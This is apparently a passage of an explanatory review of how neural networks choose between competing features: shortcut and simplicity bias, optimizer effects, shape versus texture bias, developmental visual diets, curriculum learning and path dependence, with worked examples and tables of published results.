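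These results are a reason for caution about inferring a network's preference from its internal activity, as in the experiments by Feinman and Lake and by Ritter and colleagues. A network could appear to favour colour on such a measure even if it could report shape just as accurately. A cue-conflict test of the network's answers is better evidence of which feature it relies on.

### What can change the default

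Later work shows that whether a network relies on a simple shortcut depends on how often the shortcut fails, how much data the network receives and how it learns. The early experiments alone might suggest that networks always rely on the shortcut.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a task in which the right answer depends on whether two inputs differ, but a third input gives the answer directly with few exceptions. They proved that the network learns the shortcut first, and that the shortcut then suppresses the intended rule. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100 per cent where the shortcut is right and zero where it is wrong. This happens even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn the intended rule without the shortcut.

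The proof covers only cases where exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that when exceptions remain a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the intended rule too, without forgetting the shortcut. This fits the starvation account, because examples where the shortcut fails keep producing an error signal.

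The amount of data also matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on N examples:

total cost = cost of the rule + N × cost per example.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe plus 0.6 bits per example, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits plus 0.1 bits per example. The intended rule takes 900 more bits to describe but 0.5 fewer bits per example, so its total becomes smaller after 900/0.5 = 1,800 examples. If the two rules always agree, however, both take the same number of bits per example, and the shortcut's total remains smaller however many examples there are.

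To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks on digits with misleading colours. They measured how quickly a network learned each rule when no other feature was useful, and used this to predict how much data it would take for networks to switch from one feature to another. Across all their experiments, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

More data did not always help. Some pictures also had a watermark that was hard to learn but predicted the label better than the digit, which was the intended feature. With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied on the digit because of their bias towards simplicity, but with more data they switched to the watermark. Adding data therefore helps a designer only if the intended feature is the most predictive one available.

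The training algorithm can change which features a network prefers, even when the data stay the same. Many of the early experiments used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared SGD with Adam, a widely used algorithm that scales each weight's update separately. They proved that, on a simple artificial task, gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses one feature, while a simplified form of Adam learns a bent boundary that uses two features. Adam also did better than SGD on six standard datasets with misleading features, including the pictures of digits and vehicles.

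The two-weight model helps explain why. The simplified form of Adam changes every weight by the same amount, regardless of the size of its input. Starting from zero, the weights would end at (0.25, 0.25), and the larger feature would supply 75 per cent of the answer instead of 90. The output on the conflict item would be −0.5, so the larger feature would still determine its sign, but by a smaller margin.

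Learning features more evenly is not always an advantage. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) tests Muon, a newer algorithm that tends to learn strong and weak features at the same rate. Each training picture contained a handwritten digit and a bright pixel whose position also gave the answer. When the two conflicted, the network trained with SGD mostly followed the digit, while the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. Making the pixel bright enough gave Muon the advantage, because the pixel became the stronger feature and SGD learned it first. Dragutinović and colleagues call SGD's tendency to learn features one at a time an "implicit curriculum".

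Batch size and learning rate may also affect which features a network prefers. A theoretical analysis, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), concludes that the randomness of small batches favours the intended features, while using the whole dataset for each update leads networks towards shortcuts. Hermann and Lampinen used the whole dataset for each update in their test of easy and hard features, which may have strengthened the preference they found. Batch size can't fully explain that preference, since Shah and colleagues found an extreme one with small batches. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that higher learning rates also reduce reliance on shortcuts, apparently because examples on which the shortcut fails then cause updates big enough to undo some of what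 the network has learned about it.

A designer therefore can't assume that a feature preference measured with one optimizer will hold with another. Most of these experiments used small networks and either SGD or Adam, whereas developers have used Muon to train recent large language models such as DeepSeek-V4.

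## Teaching image networks to rely on shape

A toddler learning the word "cat" and an image network learning the category "tabby cat" could each identify most cats by either outline or fur, because almost every cat they see has both. English-speaking toddlers usually come to rely on shape, but networks trained on ImageNet photographs usually don't. Several research groups have tried to change this by altering the pictures the networks learn from.

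### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, introduced the best-known cue-conflict test for image networks. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, were then the standard design for recognizing images.) They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used network, assigned that picture a 64 per cent probability of being an "Indian elephant".

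The full test had 1,280 pictures from 16 familiar categories, including bears, bottles and trucks. Geirhos and colleagues made them only from objects and textures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then chose a category. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer.

When people's answers matched either shape or texture, they matched shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16.

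These networks had extracted a good deal of information about shape that they did not use in their answers. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained a simple decoder to identify the shape category of a cue-conflict picture from a network's internal activity. The decoder was right 66 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 78 per cent for AlexNet, when guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time.

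Image networks could do without shape because texture is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that used only patches nine pixels wide, with no information about how the patches fitted together. The correct label was still among its top five predictions for 70 per cent of the photographs, compared with 93 per cent for the ordinary ResNet-50.

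### Replacing textures with brushstrokes

If networks rely on texture because it predicts the label, a designer can remove that correlation from the training images. To create Stylized-ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from about 79,000. A picture of a lemur kept its label and outline, but brushstrokes unrelated to lemurs replaced the fur. The contrasting colours and textures of the two "daxes" in Smith and colleagues' lessons for toddlers had served the same purpose.

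The network limited to nine-pixel patches now had the right label among its top five predictions only 10 per cent of the time. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures reached 79 per cent. Its shape bias was 81 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs. Both ResNet-50s had the same design, so the difference in shape bias came from the training pictures.

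The change had a cost, which depended on how Geirhos and colleagues combined the two sets of pictures:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 76.1% |
| Repainted pictures only | 60.2% |
| Both together | 74.6% |
| Both together, then photographs only | 76.7% |

The last network was also better than the first at locating objects in a scene. But the shape bias of 81 per cent was measured in the network trained only on repainted pictures, which was the least accurate of the four, so these figures don't show that a single network can have both the strong shape bias and the high accuracy.

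Two differences also weaken the experiment's parallel with the toddler studies. Texture was useless throughout the training that produced the high score, so the network never had to keep using shape when texture would have worked equally well. The test also used familiar categories instead of new names, so the network may have learned the shapes of particular categories, such as cats and trucks, without learning anything about categories in general.

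### Crops, blur and noise

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested whether texture is inherently easier than shape for convolutional networks to learn. They trained networks to classify cue-conflict pictures by shape or by texture, and compared how quickly and accurately the networks learned each task. The fairest comparison used Navon figures, in which small copies of one letter form the outline of a large, different letter. Networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data to learn the large letter. The texture preference therefore seems to come mainly from training on ImageNet, and partly from how developers prepare the photographs.

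Developers commonly alter training pictures at random to add variety, a practice called data augmentation. One standard alteration cuts out a random part of a photograph, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area, and enlarges it. A crop from the side of a cat contains plenty of fur but hardly any outline. When Hermann, Chen and Kornblith cropped the centre of every photograph instead, shape bias rose in all four networks they tested. In ResNet-50 it rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by six points.

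They then combined several changes to the training of ResNet-50. Each row of this table keeps the changes in the rows above it:

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with small random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise added | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
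| Distortions applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Simple distortions were enough to make a network favour shape, without any repainting. Sketches contain outlines but little texture, so they are a useful check on whether favouring shape helped. Almost all of the improvement on sketches came with the first set of distortions, when the network still relied mostly on texture. Shape bias then rose by another 26 points, while accuracy on sketches stayed at about 30 per cent.

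The final network matched the shape in 38 per cent of the cue-conflict pictures, the texture in 23 per cent, and neither in the remaining 38 per cent or so. The changes had greatly shifted its preference toward shape, but it still missed both about as often as before.

Changing the network itself had smaller effects. For instance, one version of ResNet-50 replaced convolution with attention, which weights parts of an image according to their content. It scored 20 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for a matching network with convolution.

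### A visual diet from birth to age 25

Colour distortion and blur also occur naturally in early life, because infants see a blurred world with weak colours and little contrast. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, collected measurements of how human sight develops from birth to the age of 25. They used them to filter a network's training pictures, which became clearer as training went on. They call this curriculum a developmental visual diet, and it has three parts:

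- **Sharpness.** The blur on each picture matches a person's visual acuity at that age. In a picture 224 pixels wide, an acuity of 20/600 corresponds to a blur with a spread of about 9 pixels, and normal adult acuity of 20/20 to about 0.3 pixels.
- **Colour.** Each picture is a blend of its greyscale and full-colour versions, and the share of colour grows with age.
- **Contrast.** A mathematical transform splits each picture into wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine ripples. The filter removes all patterns whose power is below a threshold.

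The contrast threshold at an age of *t* months is

threshold = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1).

P is the power of the strongest pattern in the picture, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The researchers choose β, which sets how severe the filter is at birth, and λ, which affects how fast it weakens. With β at 0.0001 and C at 0, the filter removes every pattern with power below one ten-thousandth of P. This threshold falls as C rises and reaches zero when C is 1. According to Lu and colleagues, the weak patterns carry little beyond uniform texture, while strong, broad patterns carry most of an object's overall form.

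Lu and colleagues trained each network for 300 passes through its data. In the three main versions of the diet, the network "aged" by one, two or four months per pass, so it reached 25 years after 300, 150 or 75 passes. With a slower schedule, the network has a longer simulated childhood and also sees a larger number of degraded pictures. The test pictures were always clear.

On ecoset, 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories, a ResNet-50 trained on clear pictures had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 62.99 per cent. The fastest version of the diet raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.03 per cent. An intermediate version reached 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The slowest reached 0.90, about the same as four-year-olds, while adults score about 0.96. The fastest version therefore produced a moderate preference for shape without reducing accuracy, unlike the changes Hermann,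 Chen and Kornblith made.

Human measurements set the general course of each filter in the diet, but Lu and colleagues chose how severe the contrast filter would be and how long the network would spend at each age. They tried 48 combinations of ageing speed, β and λ on a smaller set of photographs and selected three by their shape bias and accuracy. They then used the same settings on ecoset and ImageNet without further tuning, and shape bias rose on both. The intermediate version also raised shape bias in eight other network designs, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular combination of network and data.

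Of the three filters, contrast had the largest effect on shape bias. A network trained with only the contrast filter reached a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.85 for all three filters in the same experiment. Blur, which earlier researchers had mostly concentrated on, gave 0.41 alone and 0.44 with colour. Lu and colleagues trained only one network for each combination, so the difference between 0.41 and 0.44 may be chance. But the gap between 0.41 and 0.73 is much larger than the variation that Ritter and colleagues found among copies of a network.

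The diet resembles how a child sees more than how a child learns language. In the intermediate version, the network already had a shape bias of 0.87 at the equivalent of 20 months. Lu and colleagues compare this with toddlers, who favour shape by about the age of two. But toddlers' preference grows with the number of nouns they know and is stronger when they hear a name, which poor eyesight would not explain. The result is evidence that a period of degraded vision can produce a preference for shape, but it has little bearing on whether names do the same for children.

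The later years of the diet also have no clear parallel in how people's object recognition develops. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* reports that, when 146 children and nine adults were tested on distorted pictures, children were nearly as robust as adults by the age of five. If slowly improving eyesight helps people become robust, most of the benefit must come in early childhood.

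Infants' experience may favour shape in other ways. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, trained networks on the kind of views an animal gets as it moves around. The networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape. In controlled experiments, the researchers traced the change to seeing many views of the same object. Similarly, Perry and colleagues found that toddlers generalize better after learning from varied examples.

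### The same pictures in a different order

A network trained on the visual diet sees many degraded pictures, mostly at the start of training. Lu and colleagues trained other networks on the same stages of vision in random order to separate the effect of the order from the effect of the mix of pictures.

Networks that saw the stages in chronological order had a consistently higher shape bias than the shuffled ones from the equivalent of 20 months onwards, averaged over three training runs of each. They also made more shape choices and fewer texture choices in the middle and later parts of training. The order of the stages therefore had an effect beyond that of the stages themselves. Lu and colleagues plot this comparison over the course of training but don't give final scores, so it doesn't establish how much of the rise from 0.34 to 0.83 depended on order.

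A similar experiment gives figures for both parts. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on videos of objects, with pictures that went from grey to coloured and from blurred to sharp. The networks learned without labels, mainly by representing different views of the same thing in similar ways. Cai and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on top of each network and measured its errors on distorted pictures.

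With only the colour part of the diet, the error score was 90.8 for a network that saw full colour throughout, 87.3 for one that saw the stages in shuffled order, and 84.8 for one that saw them in the natural order. Of the 6-point improvement, 3.5 points came from the mix of stages and 2.5 from their order. A network that went from colour to grey scored 94.1, which was worse than the network with no diet.

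In another experiment, Cai and colleagues used about 35,000 video frames from a camera on a young child's head. The networks spent the first 30 per cent of training on the diet and the rest on standard training. Cai and colleagues tried two methods of learning without labels, SimCLR and DINO, each with a ResNet and a transformer, a newer type of network built around attention. Their shape-bias scores, in per cent, were:

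| Method and network | Standard training | Shuffled diet | Diet in natural order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, transformer | 19.8 | 21.1 | 29.1 |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 41.1 | 34.2 | 45.1 |
| DINO, transformer | 19.1 | 10.1 | 19.2 |
| DINO, ResNet | 19.3 | 21.7 | 24.0 |

The natural order produced a higher shape bias than the shuffled order every time, although the last difference is no larger than its margin of error. Compared with standard training, the shuffled order lowered shape bias in two cases and barely raised it in the others. Adding degraded pictures without the natural order therefore did little or nothing to increase these networks' use of shape.

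The effects are much smaller than those Lu and colleagues found, but the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Cai and colleagues used only three categories, and they divided each network's shape answers by the number of pictures that any of the three networks being compared had matched by shape or texture. A score below 50 therefore doesn't show that a network favoured texture. Their diet also used a much simpler filter for early vision, without the contrast changes that were so important in Lu and colleagues' study.

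Gradient starvation may explain why the natural order helps. Faint surface detail is missing at first, so the network has to use shape to get its answers right. When the detail returns, the network already makes fewer errors, which leaves a weaker signal for learning about texture. In the shuffled version, the network sees some clear pictures from the start and can learn shape and texture at the same time. Neither group tested this explanation directly, but it fits the observation that Lu and colleagues' networks kept most of their shape bias after the pictures became clear.

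### Whether shape makes a network more robust

Designers mostly want a network to use shape because they hope it will then cope better with poor pictures. Geirhos and colleagues found large improvements of this kind, as did Lu and colleagues. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on both photographs and repainted pictures, then tested it on 15 kinds of distortion, such as noise, fog and compression, none of which had appeared in its training. It did better than a standard network on 13 of them, and its overall error score was 69.3, compared with 76.7 for the standard network. They argued that noise, rain and snow spoil an object's texture but leave its shape mostly intact.

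In Lu and colleagues' tests with severe distortions, the visual diet doubled accuracy for noise, blur and bad weather, and tripled or quadrupled it for defects such as missing pixels. The networks were also more accurate under adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to a picture calculated to mislead a network. Against one strong attack, accuracy rose from 11 to 39 per cent.

These results don't prove that the network's preference for shape was responsible, because the researchers also changed the training pictures. A network that has seen each kind of object in thousands of painting styles might learn to ignore many irrelevant changes to a picture, whether or not it uses shape.

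In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two explanations. They trained networks on edge maps, line drawings that another network makes from photographs. Like repainting, this training increased shape bias, but it did not consistently make the networks more robust. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that repainting helps because it is good data augmentation, and that the stronger shape bias is mostly a by-product.

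Other results fit this view. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained only on repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent, yet was less robust to blur than a standard network. They suggest that it had come to depend on the sharp edges in paintings. Lu and colleagues' networks, which were trained on blurred pictures, were much more robust to blur. A network can also become robust without favouring shape so strongly. The networks that Lu and colleagues trained on adversarial attacks resisted related attacks well, despite having a lower shape bias than the networks trained on the diet.

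However, Lu and colleagues' diet did not include noise or bad weather, so practice with those distortions can't explain the networks' improvements on them. The contrast filter may have taught the networks to disregard faint detail, which noise easily corrupts. That would make them more robust and more reliant on shape, without either effect needing to cause the other. The contrast filter was the most important part of the diet for both robustness and reliance on shape.

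Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Neither shape bias nor the other biases they measured could accurately predict how well a network generalized overall. Shape bias may still help with particular kinds of picture, such as sketches, but it can't serve as a general measure of robustness.

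Some methods may not produce a preference for shape. Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) retested published methods for reducing texture bias in *BiasBed*, using strict statistical tests to account for the large differences between training runs. Some of the methods had no significant effect on the bias.

Showing that relying on shape makes networks robust would require varying a network's use of shape without changing how much distortion it sees in training. The experiments with edge maps come closest to this, and their results are evidence against the idea.

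### What the shape-bias score measures

There is also some doubt about whether the usual test measures reliance on shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the pictures and procedure that Geirhos and colleagues used:

1. The "texture" in a picture often includes colours and pieces of outline. A texture made from chairs, for example, can contain recognizable parts of chairs.
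2. The texture usually covers the background as well as the object, so the network receives more evidence for the texture answer. Networks often favour whichever feature covers more pixels, as Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues found with circles and squares.
3. People answered by clicking on small icons of the 16 categories. The icons were silhouettes, which may have encouraged people to answer by shape.

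Burgert and colleagues instead removed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy a network kept. To remove texture, they smoothed surfaces while preserving the main edges. To remove an object's overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A finer 6 × 6 grid also broke up local outlines, such as the curve of an ear or a handle. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names.

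A standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy without texture and 83 per cent when the tiles were large. With small tiles it kept 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent. The same design kept 62 per cent after training with a more modern method. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the standard network depended mainly on local outlines, and that better training can reduce this dependence.

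This is good evidence that the standard network needed more than texture, but the comparison between features is less certain. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture, while shuffling small tiles left only about 18 per cent of the shape. Smoothing may have reduced accuracy less than shuffling partly because it removed only about half of the texture. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet, which could confuse a network whichever feature it uses.

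The two tests also measure different things. A cue-conflict test shows which feature the network follows when two indicate different classes, and removing a feature shows how well the network manages without it. A network could label a cat's outline filled with elephant skin an elephant, and still recognize most ordinary cats when their fur is smoothed in the image. Both sets of results are compatible with a network that relies on small details of all kinds, including bits of outline, and makes little use of how they fit together. Nicholas Baker and colleagues had reached a similar view in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, a 2018 article that Hermann, Chen and Kornblith cite.

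A network may therefore score high on the cue-conflict test just by following local outlines. To find out whether their networks used whole shapes, Lu and colleagues tested them on IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the parts of a natural scene form a hidden shape. For instance, the trees and clearings of a forest might form a cat. A standard ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7 per cent of the pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures identified it in 14.3 per cent, despite the high shape bias that such training produces. A network trained on the slowest version of the visual diet identified it in 36.2 per cent.

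Cai and colleagues found a similar mismatch between shape bias and the ability to recognize black silhouettes from the same three categories, where guessing would be right a third of the time. For SimCLR with a ResNet, the network trained on the diet had the highest shape bias of the three networks but recognized the fewest silhouettes, 41 per cent compared with 54 per cent after standard training. For DINO with a transformer, the diet raised silhouette recognition from 51 to 62 per cent but left shape bias unchanged.

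Lu and colleagues also tested three large vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 on IllusionBench. Gemini 2.0 Flash named the hidden shape in 21.2 per cent of pictures, GPT-4o in 15.2 per cent and Llama 4 Scout in 12.5 per cent. The published instruction was to give one of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and it did not mention a hidden shape. A model that recognized both the forest and the cat could reasonably have named the forest, so the low scores do not measure shape recognition alone.

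A designer shouldn't always want a network to rely on shape. ImageNet includes many dog breeds with similar outlines, which a network may have to tell apart by their coats. Burgert and colleagues applied their method to other fields and found that networks for medical images relied most on colour, while networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture than networks for ordinary photographs did.

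## Whether order matters and whether an early preference lasts

Networks developed a stronger shape bias when they saw the stages of the visual diet in chronological order than when they saw them shuffled, so order can affect which feature a network uses. This result covers only one kind of curriculum. Researchers have compared orders of training examples since the 1990s, mostly to see whether a good order makes a network learn faster or more accurately. Few checked which feature the network used, or whether it kept using that feature later.

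### Starting small

Elman (1993, *Learning and development in neural networks*) trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" instead of "sees", the network has to retain the word "boys" through the clause "who chase dogs". When training began with the full artificial language, the network failed even on its training sentences.

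Elman then divided the training into five phases. The first had 10,000 simple sentences, and each later phase replaced another 2,500 of them with complex ones, until all were complex. This time the network learned the language well enough to handle new sentences. However, according to Rohde and Plaut's account, half of the sentences it saw were simple, compared with only a quarter in the full language. The two networks therefore differed in both the order and the mix of their sentences.

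A second experiment avoided this problem by using the full language throughout and limiting the network's memory instead. Elman at first erased the memory after every third or fourth word, then lengthened the interval phase by phase. The network again succeeded, and Elman suggested that young children's limited memory might help them learn language. He also pointed out that on some problems a network has to see all the data from the start, because it can learn the wrong generalization from a partial set.

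In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, Rohde and Plaut (1997) trained 240 similar networks on six versions of such a language. Most versions were more like English than Elman's language was, with rules about meaning as well as grammar, so that only dogs could be taken for walks. Starting with simple sentences did not reduce prediction errors in any version, and overall it increased them. The networks learned the simple patterns first even when the sentences were not sorted.

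Rohde and Plaut also used different training settings, including much larger starting weights, which may be why their networks could learn the full language when Elman's could not. They returned to the question in a longer article, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999). All of these experiments measured how accurately a network predicted words, and none tested which of two equally good cues it relied on.

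### Easy examples first

*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) introduced the term "curriculum learning" for training that starts with a narrow set of easy examples and gradually adds harder ones until it covers the full set.

Bengio and colleagues trained a network to distinguish rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It did best when it spent the first half of the available training time on easier shapes, namely squares, circles and equilateral triangles. A network trained on the easy and hard shapes together made significantly more errors than one trained with the best curriculum, so the extra easy examples can't explain the whole benefit.

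Another experiment came closer to testing which features a learner comes to rely on. A linear classifier learned from 200 examples that contained both relevant and irrelevant inputs, and the easier examples had more of their irrelevant inputs set to zero. An input of zero leaves its weight unchanged, so the early examples mostly taught the classifier about the relevant inputs. The classifier made fewer errors on new examples when it saw the easy ones first than when the order was random. Bengio and colleagues reported only these errors, not the final weights on the irrelevant inputs.

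Later evidence was less favourable. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2021) reported thousands of training runs in which ordering the examples helped little in standard training, but helped more when training time was short or some labels were wrong. Ordering may help with wrong labels because a mislabelled example usually looks hard, so an easy-first order postpones it. These experiments also measured accuracy, not which features the models used.

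### Three experiments from 2026

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) tested how the order of training text affects language models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each model was trained once on the same passages, either in random order or sorted by one of three measures: how early in life people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. For the largest model, the paper compared only random order and sorting by verb variety.

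When the passages were in random order, the smaller models' predictions got worse late in training. Sorting the passages kept training more stable, but the difference was small at 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Effects on grammar tests varied. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average, but not in the 410-million-parameter model. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on one type of quantifier by about 14 points.

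Reversing the verb order removed much of its advantage, so the direction mattered. But sorting by words also sorted the text by subject. For instance, the word-frequency order put more material from programming websites near the beginning. Elgaar and Amiri therefore can't say whether word difficulty or subject matter was responsible. They measured stability and accuracy, and did not test two features against each other.

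*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reported a much larger effect. Networks trained repeatedly on 0.3 per cent of the possible problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, in this case after 9,973. Developers usually reshuffle the examples before each pass through the data. After 5,000 passes, a network trained this way solved only 0.30 per cent of new problems. LeDoux also trained networks using the same order on every pass. With two such orders, one of them random, networks solved 99.5 per cent of new problems after 487 and 659 passes. A third, designed to interfere with learning, prevented it altogether.

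In LeDoux's explanation, each update changes the weights and therefore what the network learns from the next example. Reshuffling gives each example new neighbours on every pass, so these effects mostly cancel out, whereas a fixed order repeats them and they add up. The order also influenced which features formed inside the networks. They represented numbers using waves, whose basic frequency depended on the order of the examples, whatever the starting weights.

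This is stronger evidence for an effect of order than the earlier results, and it concerns features as well as accuracy. LeDoux could also use it to object to Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, who reshuffled the examples within each stage of their curricula and so could not have seen such effects build up. But the different frequencies were not competing rules that would lead to different answers on a test item. The effect also requires hundreds of identical passes, and developers usually train language models on most of their text only once.

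Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence* that small transformers learned more rules when the rules were introduced gradually than when they were all taught together. The models had to continue number sequences, each of which followed a hidden rule, such as adding the previous two numbers and wrapping around after 127. Models that studied all the rules together learned no more than three or four. Others started with two rules and received another whenever their accuracy reached 95 per cent. These models learned five rules with two layers and ten with four layers.

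Chen and colleagues measured accuracy and the number of passes required. Their models continued to train on the old rules after new ones were added, so the experiment does not show whether a rule would last without further training. The curriculum also changed more than the order, because the earlier rules received more training in total.

The same study did include a choice between two rules that agree. In a sequence where each number is the sum of the previous three, each number from the fifth on is also twice the previous number minus the one four places back. The second formula uses only two numbers, but it can't predict the fourth number because nothing is four places back. Models tended to learn this shortcut and get the fourth number wrong. When Chen and colleagues made errors on the fourth number count 40 times as much, without changing when the models saw it, the models learned the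 intended formula.

### How early lessons could decide the feature

The model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows how early training could settle which feature a learner uses. After training from zero weights on the ambiguous example (1, 3), it had weights (0.1, 0.3) and followed the larger second feature on the conflict item (1, −3).

Suppose a designer wants the learner to use the first feature. In the first lessons, half the inputs are (1, 3) and half are (1, −3), and the target is always 1. Only the weights (1, 0) fit both inputs, so training leads to those weights.

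The designer now switches to the ambiguous examples. The output on (1, 3) is 1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 1, which is correct. Because there is no error, the weights stay at (1, 0) however long training continues. On the conflict item the output is 1, so the model follows the first feature. Gradient starvation helps the designer here, because the intended feature leaves no error to increase the weight on the more available one.

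However, the order of the examples makes no difference here. If the designer shuffled the lessons in among the ambiguous examples, the model would still end at (1, 0). Early lessons could have an advantage in larger networks, which might otherwise learn the easy feature from the ambiguous examples and memorize the few lessons that contradict it. A network that saw the lessons first would not yet have learned the easy rule, so it couldn't treat them as exceptions.

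### How the preference can fade

Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to keep the weights small. Suppose that, once the lessons are over, each step shrinks the weights by 0.1 per cent. The other settings are the same as before, with a step size of 0.05:

| Ambiguous examples since the lessons | Weights | Output on (1, 3) | Output on (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
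| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | (0.65, 0.12) | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | (0.43, 0.19) | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| 3,000 | (0.14, 0.28) | 1.00 | −0.71 |
| Eventually | (0.10, 0.30) | 1.00 | −0.80 |

Shrinking the weights makes the output on the ambiguous example slightly too low. Gradient descent corrects the error, but it adds three times as much to w₂ as to w₁ because the second feature is three times as large. Thousands of these small corrections shift the model's reliance from the first feature to the second. After about 800 steps the model's answer on the conflict item flips, but a designer who watched only the training error would not notice, because the output on the training examples never falls more than about 0.2 per cent below the target.

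Order now matters, and in this model the start is the worst place for the lessons. Lessons at the end would leave the weights close to (1, 0). Lessons scattered throughout training would also work. If a tenth of all examples were conflict items with the right answer, the weights would settle on average near (0.95, 0.01). Even one in a hundred would keep them near (0.68, 0.11), so the first feature would still outweigh the second.

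Real networks do not always lose an early preference so easily. Lu and colleagues' fastest visual diet reached adult vision a quarter of the way through training. The network then trained on clear photographs, in which texture was again a useful cue, but still finished with about twice the shape bias of a normally trained network.

### The dispute about path dependence

Path dependence is the extent to which early training has lasting effects. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) describes two extremes. When path dependence is high, the network keeps using the features it learns early, so inspecting it halfway through training gives a good idea of the finished model, and a small early intervention can have a large effect. When path dependence is low, different training paths produce much the same model, and later learning often replaces what the network learned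 before.

Hebbar and Hubinger give possible reasons why an early preference might last and why it might not. Features learned early can remove the error signal that others need, as in the two-weight model. But a network may suddenly learn a better method late in training and stop using its earlier ones. Hebbar and Hubinger did not take a side, and hoped that others would run experiments to settle the matter.

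Their distinction between connected and separate solutions helps explain when a preference would last. In the two-weight model, all the weights that fit the ambiguous data lie on a single line, so even slight decay can move the model along it from one end towards the other. A larger network might instead have separate groups of solutions, with worse solutions in between. A weak lesson would then fade almost completely as further training returned the network to its old solution, but a strong enough lesson would move the network into another group, where it would stay.

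The best-known evidence for low path dependence comes from Mingard and colleagues' *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler?* (2021). They trained networks many times from random starting weights and counted how often each pattern of answers to new examples appeared. They then estimated how often the same pattern would appear if someone picked weights at random and kept only those that fitted the training data. The two frequencies were similar, which suggests that what a network learns depends largely on the data and the network's design, and much less on the details of the path training takes.

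*You Are What You Eat* (2025) draws on a theory of Bayesian learning in which a simpler but less accurate solution can beat a more accurate and complex one. On this view, a designer should concentrate on the data as a whole, because the data determine which solution has the advantage.

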